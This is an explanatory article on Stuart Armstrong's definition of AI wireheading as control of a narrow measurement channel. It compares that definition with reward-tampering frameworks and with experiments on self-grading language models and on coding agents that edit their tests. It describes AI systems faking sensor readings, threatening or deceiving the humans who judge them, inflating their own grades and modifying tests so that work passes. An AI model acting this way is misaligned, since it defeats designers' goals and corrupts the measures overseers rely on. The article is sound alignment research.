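# Stuart Armstrong's definition of AI wireheading as control of a narrow measurement channel

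## What the definition says and which definitions it answers

In artificial intelligence, wireheading is a failure in which a system gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score, without doing the task the score was meant to track. People in the field used the word for years without agreeing on exactly what it covered. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tried to settle this in *Defining AI wireheading*, published in November 2019 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much AI alignment research first appears. He proposes that an AI wireheads when it takes control of a narrow channel meant to measure its goal, instead of pursuing the goal.

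An agent is any system that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. A reward is a number the agent receives as a sign of how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training such systems, the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately clever program tries to win, but a clever enough one works out that it can alter its sensors to always report the maximum reward, and then it has no reason to try to win.

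A proxy is a quantity that an agent optimises in place of the real goal because the two usually go together. In the January post *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) describes a human tester who presses a button whenever an AI seems to be behaving well. The AI's reward depends entirely on the button. The presses are a proxy for good behaviour, and an AI that tricks the tester gets them without behaving well.

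### Rats, then fiction, then machines

The idea of wireheading began with an experiment on rats at McGill University in 1953. James Olds, who was working with Peter Milner, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open test area and pressed a button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, he noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst. The laboratory then tested the effect in a Skinner chamber, a box in which an animal works a lever for a reward. Olds and Milner published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). In later experiments, rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour, and some starved when they had to choose between the current and food.

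The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers", published in *Galaxy* in January 1969, a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and grinning, with an implant that had been feeding current to the pleasure centres of his brain. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), the implant is a "droud" and the dead man a "current" addict. Niven also calls such a person a "wirehead", and a 2004 novel of his, excerpted by its publisher Macmillan, uses the two terms side by side. Dagon, a commenter on Armstrong's January post, traced the usage to Niven "around 1970, as far as I can tell", and pointed out that it meant brain stimulation as an addictive pleasure and had nothing to do with an agent rewriting itself.

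Wireheading in rats has a close parallel in machines that have a reward signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares a rat pushing a bar that sends current to its reward centre with a reinforcement learning agent in a 2011 model by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. The agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that distorts its perceptions before they reach it, and uses the box to raise the reward it observes. Hibbard calls this a precise analogy, and adds that the analogy can't be quite as precise for an agent with no reward signal. The popular explanation is still close to the rat case. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* uses the image of a counter in the agent's head that records how satisfied it is, and something reaching in to push the counter up.

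That picture is clear enough for a counter, but much less clear for an AI that targets something outside itself, as in most of Armstrong's examples.

### Six ways to earn the reward

Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather. Its task is to increase air pressure, and it gets a reward for doing so. He lists six things it might do and judges whether each would be wireheading.

| What the AI does | Where it intervenes | Armstrong's verdict |
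|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | Its own memory | Clearly wireheading |
| Alters the input wire to that counter | The signal on its way in | Clearly wireheading |
| Threatens the humans who decide what to put on the wire | The judges | Clearly wireheading |
| Takes over the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure | The instruments | Clearly wireheading |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air | The air next to the instruments | Clearly wireheading |
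| Fills the atmosphere with CO₂ | The atmosphere | Not a central example: a failure of alignment, but apparently not wireheading |

The cases move outward from the machine, and by the third the AI is no longer tampering with any part of itself. In the fifth, the barometers work and the pressure around each of them really is high, but it no longer indicates the pressure anywhere else.

Air pressure at the ground comes from the weight of the gas overhead, so releasing enough CO₂ raises it everywhere. The barometers record the rise correctly, and the humans give the reward in good faith. But they wanted higher pressure because it brings pleasant weather, and they never specified that the air should stay breathable. Armstrong starts to call this wireheading, as before, then reconsiders: "Clearly wire... actually, that's not so clear at all." He concludes that wireheading doesn't include every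 perverse instantiation, the usual term for fulfilling the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

Armstrong treats these intuitive verdicts as data that a good definition has to fit. Few people will dispute the first five. What follows depends mostly on the sixth, which he is least sure of.

### A definition that covers too little

Armstrong calls the first kind of rival definition "prescriptivist". Such a definition sets up a specific situation, often with a causal diagram (a drawing of what influences what), and labels a particular violation in it as wireheading. In his example, the agent changes a measured value without changing the thing measured. He says this is correct as far as it goes, and he includes some of his own work in this category. For instance, his *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018) locates the fault in a causal arrow from an AI to the facts it is meant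 to learn.

Everitt and Hutter's paper is a good specimen, worked out in full. The world is in some state s. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at s and issues an "inner reward" equal to u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function, the correct score for every possible state. The agent never sees this number. It sees an observed reward r, and the two are related by

r = d(u\*(s)),

where d, the "self-delusion function", stands for whatever the agent has done to the signal along the way. If the agent has done nothing, d hands back the number it was given. If the agent has fixed its sensor to report 1, then d gives 1 whatever the judge decided. Wireheading is the gap that the agent opens between the inner reward and r.

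Everitt and Hutter define the situation precisely enough to prove something about it, which a looser definition would hardly allow. They restrict the agent to actions for which the rewards it expects to observe match the rewards it would expect from its beliefs about the true utility function. For an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, they show that r then drops out of the quantity the agent maximises, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the sensor.

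The drawback appears when the diagram is applied to the weather AI. Rewriting the counter and altering the wire fit, since both happen between the judge and the agent. Threatening the humans doesn't fit, because the judge in this model issues the true score by construction, and the model doesn't allow for a frightened judge. Faking the barometer readings doesn't fit either, because the judge sees the state of the world directly and not through instruments. Since d is only a function from the score that was due to the score that arrived, one could stretch it to cover the fear and the faked readings. But it would then also cover the CO₂ case, in which the air is bad and the true score is low, yet the agent receives the full reward.

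Armstrong's own sample formula has a similar weakness, as the domes example shows. Its result depends on what someone happened to write in the diagram beforehand as the thing being measured. The AI with the domes really has changed the pressure at each barometer, so the formula doesn't classify it as wireheading if that is the measured quantity, but does if the measured quantity is the pressure of the atmosphere.

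### A definition that covers too much

The second rival definition dates from 2012, when a LessWrong contributor writing as Anja tried to find what the community's stock examples of wireheading had in common. The examples included the rat at its lever, heroin addiction, philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies a perfectly pleasant virtual life, and an AI that resets its utility function to return the maximum. Anja thought that in all of them an agent produces counterfeit utility.

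No agent has enough computing power to calculate how well the world is going by its true utility, so it uses its model of the world to calculate a substitute utility that requires less computation. The two usually agree well enough. Under Anja's definition, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits some discrepancy between its true utility, calculated from reality, and its substitute utility, calculated from the model. It wireheads itself if it creates or seeks out such discrepancies.

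This definition covers all of the first five weather cases, but Armstrong objects that it is too broad. He finds it almost as general as applying the term "wireheading" to every instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises it as a target. Anja knew the definition was broad, and wondered whether confirmation bias and self-serving bias might count as weak forms of wireheading.

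A footnote to *Defining AI wireheading* gives a counterexample based on this complaint. Suppose the AI's world model represents air pressure but lacks enough detail about which gases the air contains. The model represents an atmosphere full of CO₂ only as one at high pressure, and the substitute utility is high. The true utility is low because people have to breathe the CO₂. The AI pumps out CO₂ because its model doesn't distinguish this from ordinary high-pressure air. This exploits the kind of discrepancy Anja described, so Anja's definition counts the AI as wireheaded.

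The argument works only for readers who share the sixth verdict, that the CO₂ plan isn't wireheading. Readers who would call the plan wireheading will see no problem with Anja's definition, and Armstrong's wording ("doesn't seem to be") leaves them some room to disagree. The footnote does show that Anja's definition cannot distinguish the CO₂ plan from the faked barometers, and most people would want some word for the difference.

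### The four conditions

What the first five cases share, Armstrong argues, is a property of the world that somebody wants to optimise, and a much smaller system that estimates this property. The AI goes for the estimate. His definition makes this general, and it comes apart into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. There is an implicit goal, G, which is what the designers want from the AI, whether or not they have written it down.
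2. The agent does not move towards G.
3. Instead it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure G".
4. After the manipulation, the channel no longer measures G.

A measurement channel is anything that carries information about how far the AI has achieved G. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the part of the world that G is about.

The AI that sets the barometers meets all four conditions. G is higher atmospheric pressure, for the sake of better weather. The AI leaves the atmosphere as it was, so it has not moved towards G. It has manipulated a collection of instruments, tiny compared with the atmosphere, which people built and read to learn the pressure. The instruments now show high pressure whatever the weather does, so their readings no longer carry any information about G. The case of the threatened humans also meets the four conditions, with their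 statements as the channel. Before the threat, those statements depended on what the humans believed about the pressure, and now they depend on fear. The CO₂ plan fails the third condition, because the AI is manipulating something as large as the goal itself.

Without the fourth condition, the definition would count some innocent behaviour as wireheading. An AI that spends a morning recalibrating faulty barometers is manipulating a narrow measurement channel and, for that morning, isn't raising the pressure. It isn't wireheading, because the channel measures G better afterwards. The second condition is less clear. Armstrong writes "instead of moving towards G", which fits an AI that only fakes its results, but he doesn't say how to treat one that raises the pressure a little and exaggerates the rest. A natural reading would count the exaggeration as wireheading and the real increase as not,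 but the wording doesn't require it.

Armstrong deliberately leaves the channel unspecified in his four conditions, to avoid the problem with causal diagrams. A prescriptive definition fixes in advance which link the agent must not touch, so it does not cover an agent that interferes somewhere else. Under Armstrong's definition, one first checks whether some feature of the situation can usefully be treated as a narrow measurement channel, and only then applies the test. The channel can be a memory register, a wire, a frightened official or a few cubic metres of air under a dome.

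The word "usefully" leaves a good deal to judgment, though. Two people can disagree about whether some part of a system is a channel, or whether it is narrow, and the definition has no procedure for settling the matter. Everitt and Hutter could write their condition into an agent, but nobody could do the same with Armstrong's without first deciding what the channels are, which brings back the step he removed.

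Armstrong accepts from the start that the definition "won't be - and can't be - perfectly sharp". He asks only that it give clear examples of wireheading and of non-wireheading, with some ambiguous ones in between. He shows how to construct ambiguous cases by letting the domes around the barometers grow until they merge into a single dome over the whole planet.

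## Testing the two main conditions: an intended goal and a narrow channel

Because Armstrong's definition depends on an implicit goal, nobody can tell whether an AI is wireheading by examining the AI alone. Armstrong had argued this ten months earlier with his example of the tester and the button. An AI that tricks the tester into pressing the button is wireheading. But if the human is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers just want the inspector to press the button and leave, Armstrong calls the same trick efficiency, because the AI has done exactly what its designers wanted.

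The software and the behaviour are the same in both versions, but the press is a proxy for the goal in one and the goal itself in the other. *Defining AI wireheading* gives a less extreme example, in which an AI competes with another for the highest score in a game and its owners don't care how it gets the points. Seizing the score wouldn't be wireheading, because the score is all the owners want.

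Whether the AI is wireheading depends on whose goal one uses. The government presumably sent the inspector to find out whether the AI behaves well, and it sees the press only as a sign of that. By the government's goal, the AI has taken over a narrow channel and is wireheading. So a verdict of "not wireheading" doesn't mean the AI is safe or its designers are honest.

This makes it harder to write software that detects wireheading, because the software would need some information about what people want, though perhaps not much. In the button example, the only information it needs is whether the designers want the button pressed for its own sake. Armstrong believes that three other research areas also need at least a partial account of human values: value learning (getting an AI to work out what people want), low impact (limiting its side effects) and corrigibility (getting it to accept correction).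 He says he came to this view by working on them, and the post doesn't argue for it.

### How relative is it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had made a similar point in 2012 in a comment on Anja's definition. He argued that an AI of this kind does what its builders defined it to do, without inner conflict, and counts as wireheaded only because they intended something else. He thought human wireheads were different, because in them one part of the personality gets its pleasure at the expense of the others. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, reached the same conclusion about machines by comparing them with a utilitarian who maximises pleasure. When an agent instructed to maximise reward exploits a loophole, the exploit is bad only by some outside standard, such as what the designer wants.

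Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on Armstrong's January post, applied the idea to people. A heroin addict may feel that taking the drug is just getting what they want, and it is wireheading only in someone else's judgment. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts sometimes prefer not to have the drug. He called himself a minor news addict and said he had done things he didn't want to do before, during or after doing them. His reply supports Yudkowsky's distinction between a person, who can fail by their own standards, and the AI with the button, which meets the only standard it has.

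Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper that includes the self-delusion function, asked whether this resembled the "stance-dependency" of agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that one can explain a system by its mechanics or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and that people find the first approach more useful for stones and the second for animals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. An observer starts with even odds that a system is an agent, watches what it does, and compares how well its actions can be predicted from a goal it pursues and from a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "keep the room close to the set temperature" is about as simple as "heat when the room is too cold". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement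 of agency needs a frame of reference, including a choice of what counts as a meaningful goal. Otherwise one could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill.

Armstrong answered that the two were analogous "to some extent", and I think the hedge matters.

The observer in Orseau and colleagues' calculation works from behaviour and some prior assumptions. In the button example, the AI behaves identically in both cases, so watching it would not tell them apart. But once the designers' goal is known, who the observer is matters much less. Two people who explain the AI very differently can still agree that it tricked a tester whose approval was supposed to be informative.

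What people say they want can also affect what an AI learns from the same behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes language models that learned to reward hack, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given. These models also became more misaligned in other tests. Models whose training prompts presented the hacking as aligned behaviour scored much like models that had never learned to hack. Using synthetic documents to teach models that hacking was aligned did not give the same protection, although the models adopted the belief. The parallel with the inspector is loose, because a prompt that approves of hacking doesn't make it what the developers want.

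Worley also pointed out that Goodharting in general is just as relative to an intended goal. This seems right, because a measure can only fail to track a goal if somebody has that goal. Since other failures of a proxy also depend on an intended goal, only the narrow channel can distinguish wireheading from them in Armstrong's definition.

### Bigger and bigger domes

The CO₂ plan fails the narrowness test because it changes the air over the whole planet, while the small domes pass easily. Suppose the world has 10,000 barometers and the AI puts a one-square-metre dome over each. The Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the domes initially cover roughly one part in 51 billion of it, but the AI then makes them bigger.

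| Area of each dome | Share of the Earth's surface under domes |
|---|---|
| 1 square metre | 0.000000002% |
| 1 square kilometre | 0.002% |
| 510 square kilometres | 1% |
| 25,500 square kilometres | 50% |
| 51,000 square kilometres | 100%, ignoring gaps and overlaps |

The first row is wireheading and the last isn't, but no row in between is an obvious place to draw the line. Area is also a crude measure, because domes over the largest cities could hold a great many people while covering very little of the planet. Those people would get some of the better weather the designers wanted, and the barometers would again carry some information about the air people live in. As the domes grow, the AI no longer fails the goal completely and the channel is no longer useless, so the other conditions become doubtful along with narrowness.

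Chinese officials have done something similar with air pollution. China has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005, and *Strategic capture* (2025) links this to concerns that local governments were manipulating pollution data. In Xi'an in 2016, according to a court case summarised by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental agreements, defendants interfered with the instruments themselves by repeatedly getting into a monitoring station and stuffing cotton yarn into its samplers. Caixin Global's *What Bad Air?* (2018) reports a case closer to the small domes, in which the city of Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray water vapour near two monitoring stations during a bout of smog. The city had bought the trucks to drive around fighting dust, so spraying all over the city would have been their intended use.

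One commenter on Armstrong's definition argued that a small change in an AI's utility function can cause a sudden jump in its best plan. According to the commenter, one simple function leads to small domes and another to a single large dome, but no reasonably simple function in between leads to medium-sized ones. The commenter therefore denied that the growing domes are like the paradox of the heap, in which grains of sand are removed one by one and no one can say when the heap stops being a heap.

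A toy calculation shows how such a jump could happen. Let s be the share of the Earth's surface under domes. The barometers show their maximum as soon as the smallest domes are up. Suppose the AI gives weight w to the average pressure of the planet and 1 − w to the barometer readings, and let c be the cost of covering the whole planet. Its total is then

(1 − w) + ws − cs = (1 − w) + (w − c)s.

If w is less than c, every extra square metre lowers the total, so the AI builds the smallest domes it can. If w is greater than c, every extra square metre raises the total, so the AI covers the planet with domes. Medium-sized domes are never better than both extremes.

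This result depends on a constant cost per square metre. If building gets more expensive as the domes spread, so that the total cost is cs², the best share to cover is w/(2c), up to a maximum of 1. If w and c are both one half, the AI covers half the planet. An AI that ran out of materials might also stop partway.

Even if the commenter were right about the jump, it would only affect which domes an AI is likely to build. A concept can have borderline cases that never occur. If every adult were either 150 or 200 centimetres tall, a person of 175 centimetres would still be a borderline case of "tall". The jump might still make the definition easier to use, because the hard cases might seldom come up. Another commenter observed that borderline cases like these concern the meaning of a word, not uncertainty about the world. Someone could know the size of every dome and the pressure inside it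 and still not know whether to call the plan wireheading.

### A boat, a city and a grade

Measuring size in square metres is little help in a computer game. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

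Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading. The game world isn't very rich, and the designers meant the agent to go round and hit targets, so it has only found an unusual way of doing that. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent got a high score by going in circles in a corner of SimCity, a game about building and running a city. The score there is supposed to reflect tax revenues, population, amenities and much else, and going in circles is narrow by comparison.

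Armstrong's verdict on the boat depends on how one describes the goal. He includes hitting targets in it, whereas OpenAI describes the goal as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. If the targets are only a way of measuring the race, three of them in a lagoon look like a fairly narrow channel. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to make a task easier to learn, and says that it changed the best strategy from racing to circling. On that account, the designers chose a bad objective and the agent followed it. This fits Armstrong's verdict but doesn't prove it, because his definition can count an agent as wireheading even when the measuring system works as built, as the barometers under the small domes do.

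In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one version, the grade was the reward. The channel in this version was clearly narrow, because it was a single number that the model wrote itself. When the model Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence news summaries in this version, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward was an outside score.

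The other model, Mistral-7B, is harder to classify because on simple arithmetic it inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right. Armstrong's second condition leaves this mixed case open. Africa and Ting call the inflation wireheading anyway, and conclude that wireheading and learning the task can occur together.

### Two cases Armstrong doesn't consider

Both of these cases are invented. In one, the goal is narrow. An AI has to keep a single small vial of vaccine cold, and a temperature sensor about the size of the vial sits beside it. The AI chills the sensor and lets the vaccine spoil. Most people would call this wireheading, just like faking the barometers, yet the sensor isn't much smaller than the vial. Defining the channel as only the sensor's final signal, which is a number, would make it narrow, but the AI chills the whole sensor. That definition would also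 make the CO₂ plan look narrow, since the plan ends in a set of barometer readings.

In the other case, the channel is as large as the goal. An AI must make sure that every adult on Earth understands its plans, and it checks by asking them. It tells everyone the same convincing lie, and billions of people sincerely answer that they understand. This is the same trick as with the tester, and it would be strange if it stopped being wireheading once the AI had fooled enough people. But the AI has manipulated the minds of everyone the goal was about, so the channel isn't small the way a barometer is small compared with the atmosphere.

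One possible solution, suggested by the SimCity example, is to call a channel narrow when it captures little of the goal. A person's "yes, I understand" says little about whether they understand, just as a score says little about whether a city is well run. But air pressure is also a poor measure of pleasant weather, since the pressure can be right when nobody can breathe the air. The CO₂ plan would then count as wireheading, although Armstrong required a narrow channel in order to exclude it. Defining narrowness by physical size would still exclude the plan, but Armstrong would have to accept that an AI can avoid wireheading by deceiving everyone.

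## How the definition relates to reward tampering

Reward tampering is an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. This definition depends on how the agent got its reward, so it doesn't require deciding how narrow a channel has to be. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues developed this idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), first released in 2019.

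They start from two rewards. The observed reward is the one the agent receives, and the intended reward is the one it would receive if the reward process worked as its designers meant. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, R a general formula for scoring states, and Θ the settings of that formula. Then

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ\*)

where Θₜ stands for the settings in force at time t and Θ\* for the settings the designers want. Both lines score the same state, so any difference between them comes from the settings.

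The paper's running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. One setting determines whether each diamond there adds or subtracts a point, and another does the same for rocks. The designers want diamonds to add a point and rocks to subtract one. The program initially rewards rocks by mistake, but a user on the grid corrects this if the agent visits. The grid also has two squares that flip the settings when the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises observed reward makes both settings positive and then pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it receives 3, although the intended reward is −1.

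This is reward function tampering. The designers assume certain conditions will hold and lead the program's reward function to match the intended one, and the agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. On the grid, the conditions are that the agent keeps off the two squares and doesn't walk around the user to avoid being corrected. Avoiding the user fits Armstrong's definition less well, because he describes a channel that stops measuring the goal after the agent manipulates it, whereas here the measure was wrong from the start and the agent only prevents its correction.

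Input tampering corrupts the information the reward function receives but leaves the function itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼₜ describes how the features that matter for the task appear in the reward function's input. Some variation in this link is harmless, such as when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the link outside the range the designers intended. In a second version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. In another example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving.

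Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" much more narrowly than Armstrong does, applying it only to tampering with the reward function's code or output. By their usage, the faked barometers are reward tampering but not wireheading. A later post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, narrows the word further to direct tampering with the reward signal that goes into the learning algorithm, and lists changes to the reward function separately.

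### What the formal account needs to know

Everitt and colleagues point out that reward function tampering can't be determined from the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, which lists states, actions and rewards. Somebody also has to say which part of the environment is the reward function and what the agent was supposed to leave alone. Without those labels, the squares that flip the settings can't be distinguished from other squares worth visiting. The "intended range" in input tampering requires the same kind of knowledge, so the account depends on designers' intentions about as much as Armstrong's does.

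Everitt and colleagues' approach is also prescriptive in Armstrong's sense, because it fixes a causal diagram beforehand. This lets them show which agents have no reason to tamper. One such agent judges every plan by its current reward function and plans as though that function would never change. Under stated assumptions, it gains nothing by altering the function or avoiding a correction, and on the grid it ends up collecting diamonds. Another agent also judges plans by its current function but accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks.

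### Gaming, tampering and the weather

Everitt commented under *Defining AI wireheading* that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He preferred to start with reward hacking, meaning any case in which the observed reward differs from the true reward or from performance on the task. He divided it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes rewards, and reward tampering, where the agent modifies that process. An agent might tamper with its reward function, its observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. He suggested that Armstrong's definition would, in these terms, be something like "tampering with goal measurement".

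The weather AI's six plans fit the scheme unevenly.

| Plan | Type | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the reward counter | Reward function tampering | Good, since the AI changes the function's output |
| Alter the input wire | Reward function tampering or input tampering | Depends on whether the humans or the counter are the reward function |
| Threaten the humans | Tampering of some kind | Doubtful |
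| Set the barometers to read high | Input tampering | Good |
| Put small domes over the barometers | Input tampering | Good if what matters is the pressure of the whole atmosphere |
| Fill the atmosphere with CO₂ | Gaming | Good if what matters is pressure, less so if it is pleasant weather |

The threat to the humans is hard to classify because Armstrong's story doesn't specify their role. If they turn barometer readings into a reward, they are the reward function, and the threat changes the rule they apply. If they only give feedback that trains a program to do this, the threat corrupts the training, which Everitt and colleagues also treat as reward function tampering. But if the counter is the reward function and their statements are its input, the threat is input tampering. Everitt's category for user preferences doesn't quite fit either, because frightened people still prefer good weather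 and only report something else. The AI has tampered with something under each interpretation, and Armstrong's definition doesn't require us to identify which part.

The line between gaming and tampering isn't entirely firm. The introduction to the 2021 paper excludes gaming from reward tampering, but a later passage describes input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function with corrupted input. Another commenter on Armstrong's post similarly described wireheading as specification gaming that is "egregious in its focus on the measurement channel".

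Everitt's translation leaves out the word "narrow", which changes how some cases are classified. An AI that convinces every adult on Earth that they understand its plans has tampered with the measurement, and so has an AI that chills a temperature sensor as large as the vial of vaccine beside it. Both cases were hard to classify by size. The uncertainty is now about which features matter. If pressure is the feature that matters, the CO₂ plan is not tampering, because the barometers still respond to pressure as they always did. If the feature is pleasant weather, one could argue that the AI has broken the link between the weather and the readings.

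### The bot that gives away the password

Armstrong had already considered an AI that interferes with what it is supposed to find out. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot guards the secret parts of an internet forum. It gets a reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and it identifies them by a password, "Fidelio". At first the bot only waits for people to type the password. Armstrong then lets it send them a fixed message asking for it, and this does no harm.

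If the bot can send any message, it can tell every user the password, wait for them to type it, and let them all in. The bot then controls what looked like a fact about each user. Armstrong calls a learning process like this riggable, and he considers AIs that learn their values from people particularly vulnerable to this problem.

This example easily meets the four conditions. The forum's owners want to keep unauthorised people out, but the bot lets everyone in by telling them the password. It manipulates a single typed word, which no longer shows who is authorised. In Everitt and colleagues' terms this looks like input tampering, because the rule "reward entry with the right password" hasn't changed. As a commenter pointed out, knowing a password was a very poor proxy for authorisation in the first place, but it worked well enough until the bot started sharing the password.

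One remedy is to make the learning process uninfluenceable, a term Everitt and colleagues take from later work by Armstrong and co-authors. They use it to mean that the expected result of learning a reward function is the same whatever the agent does. In one method, the agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and uses people's feedback only as evidence about it. In another, the agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

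In the forum example, the harmless policy could be to send only the standard request. The bot would then get its reward for admitting users who would have typed the password after that request alone, and giving the password away would not increase its reward. It would still need a good estimate of what each user would have done. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent of this kind may seek more information than people want to give, and might interrogate them forcefully to get it.

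### When tampering is the best policy

Africa and Ting state the difference between doing a task and tampering as a condition on actions. An action a brings about a new state of the world s′, which the agent can't see directly. The agent gets an observation o, and its reward depends on o alone. An action is task-focused if

O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′),

where O gives the probability of each observation. In words, anyone who knows the state learns nothing more about the observation from knowing the action. An agent wireheads when it chooses an action outside this group to exploit the way observations come about.

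They then prove a short lemma. Suppose that a tampering action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while no task-focused action earns more than some r below 1 on average. An agent that tampers forever collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step. A single task-focused action earns at least 1 − r less on average than tampering, and the agent can never make up the difference, because no later reward exceeds 1. The best policy is therefore to tamper at every step. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that tampering is always possible, works perfectly and involves no loss of reward. The lemma also concerns the best policy, which training may not find.

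The experiment on self-grading models had three conditions. The reward was an outside score in the first and the model's own grade of its answer in the second. In the third, the model still graded its answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the model's power to set its own reward.

Llama received high rewards for poor summaries when it graded them itself, but the reward explains only part of the gap between grades and accuracy. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not affect it. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to baseline overconfidence. Some of it may come from their measure of accuracy, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score far below 1, so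 even a fair grade might look inflated. The summaries were also less accurate when Llama's own grades set the reward than when an outside score did, which is better evidence that the model gave up on the task.

### The domes and the camera

Africa and Ting don't apply their condition to anything like the small domes, so this paragraph extends it beyond their paper. Pumping air into a dome changes the state of the world, and the barometer responds to the air around it. Anyone who knows the full state, including the air in the dome, can work out the reading without knowing what the AI did. Building domes is therefore a task-focused action under the condition. So is setting the barometers by hand, if the state includes the position of every screw, and even rewriting the counter, if the state includes the AI's memory. If the state describes the world completely, no action counts as wireheading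 under this condition.

Everitt and colleagues address the same difficulty using an agent that holds a picture in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state hasn't changed. They therefore define input tampering by the link between observations and task-relevant features only. If the state in Africa and Ting's condition is likewise just the pressure of the atmosphere, building a dome raises the reading while the state stays practically the same, and the action is no longer task-focused.

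This repair is incomplete because the condition covers only the latest action. A dome built in March still raises the reading in April, when the AI may be doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues' model handles this better because an altered link can carry over from one step to the next. Both approaches still require someone to choose the task-relevant features, which takes the same knowledge of the designers' goal that Armstrong's definition requires.

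### An agent that tampers when it shouldn't

In Africa and Ting's lemma, tampering yields more reward than the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied agents that would get less reward by abandoning the task. In the main game, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received reward for finishing and for relieving three "needs": for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors.

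Each of the three needs started at 0.5. Metoyer measured their combined strength as the sum of their squares, which was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 at the start. The reward at each step was the fall in this sum. Over a game, these rewards add up to the starting sum minus the final sum, so no agent could get more than 0.75 from relieving its needs, however long it played.

Metoyer then made one otherwise useless action reset all the needs to zero. Agents learned to solve the game in 2 of 80 runs with this action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, they learned to do so in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. Yet in all 200 layouts of the main game that Metoyer checked, an agent could reset its needs once or twice, finish the game and earn at least 1.46, about twice the most it could earn without finishing. One plausible explanation is that an agent whose needs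 are already close to zero gets little reward for picking up the key or opening the door, and so rarely learns what those actions lead to. In one of the settings, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset led agents to solve the game in all 20 runs again, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3.

Metoyer classes the reset as input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself. It is less clear whether the agents wireheaded in Armstrong's sense. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset on only 6 and 10 percent of steps, below the 14 percent expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. Metoyer cautiously concludes that the agents failed to learn the task and adjusted their use of the reset to how fast the needs grew. Armstrong's phrase "instead of moving towards G" suggests an agent that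 has found an easier way to score, but many of these agents had learned very little. The best possible player wouldn't be a clear example either, because it would use the reset and still finish the game.

### Agents that edit their tests

Coding agents based on language models now often have the chance to tamper. Some benchmarks score them by running tests on the files they leave behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) points out that the agent controls those files. The benchmark ImpossibleBench changes existing coding tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass. *Truthgate* cites its finding that leading models often passed anyway. Their methods included modifying the tests, redefining how the program compares two values, and writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

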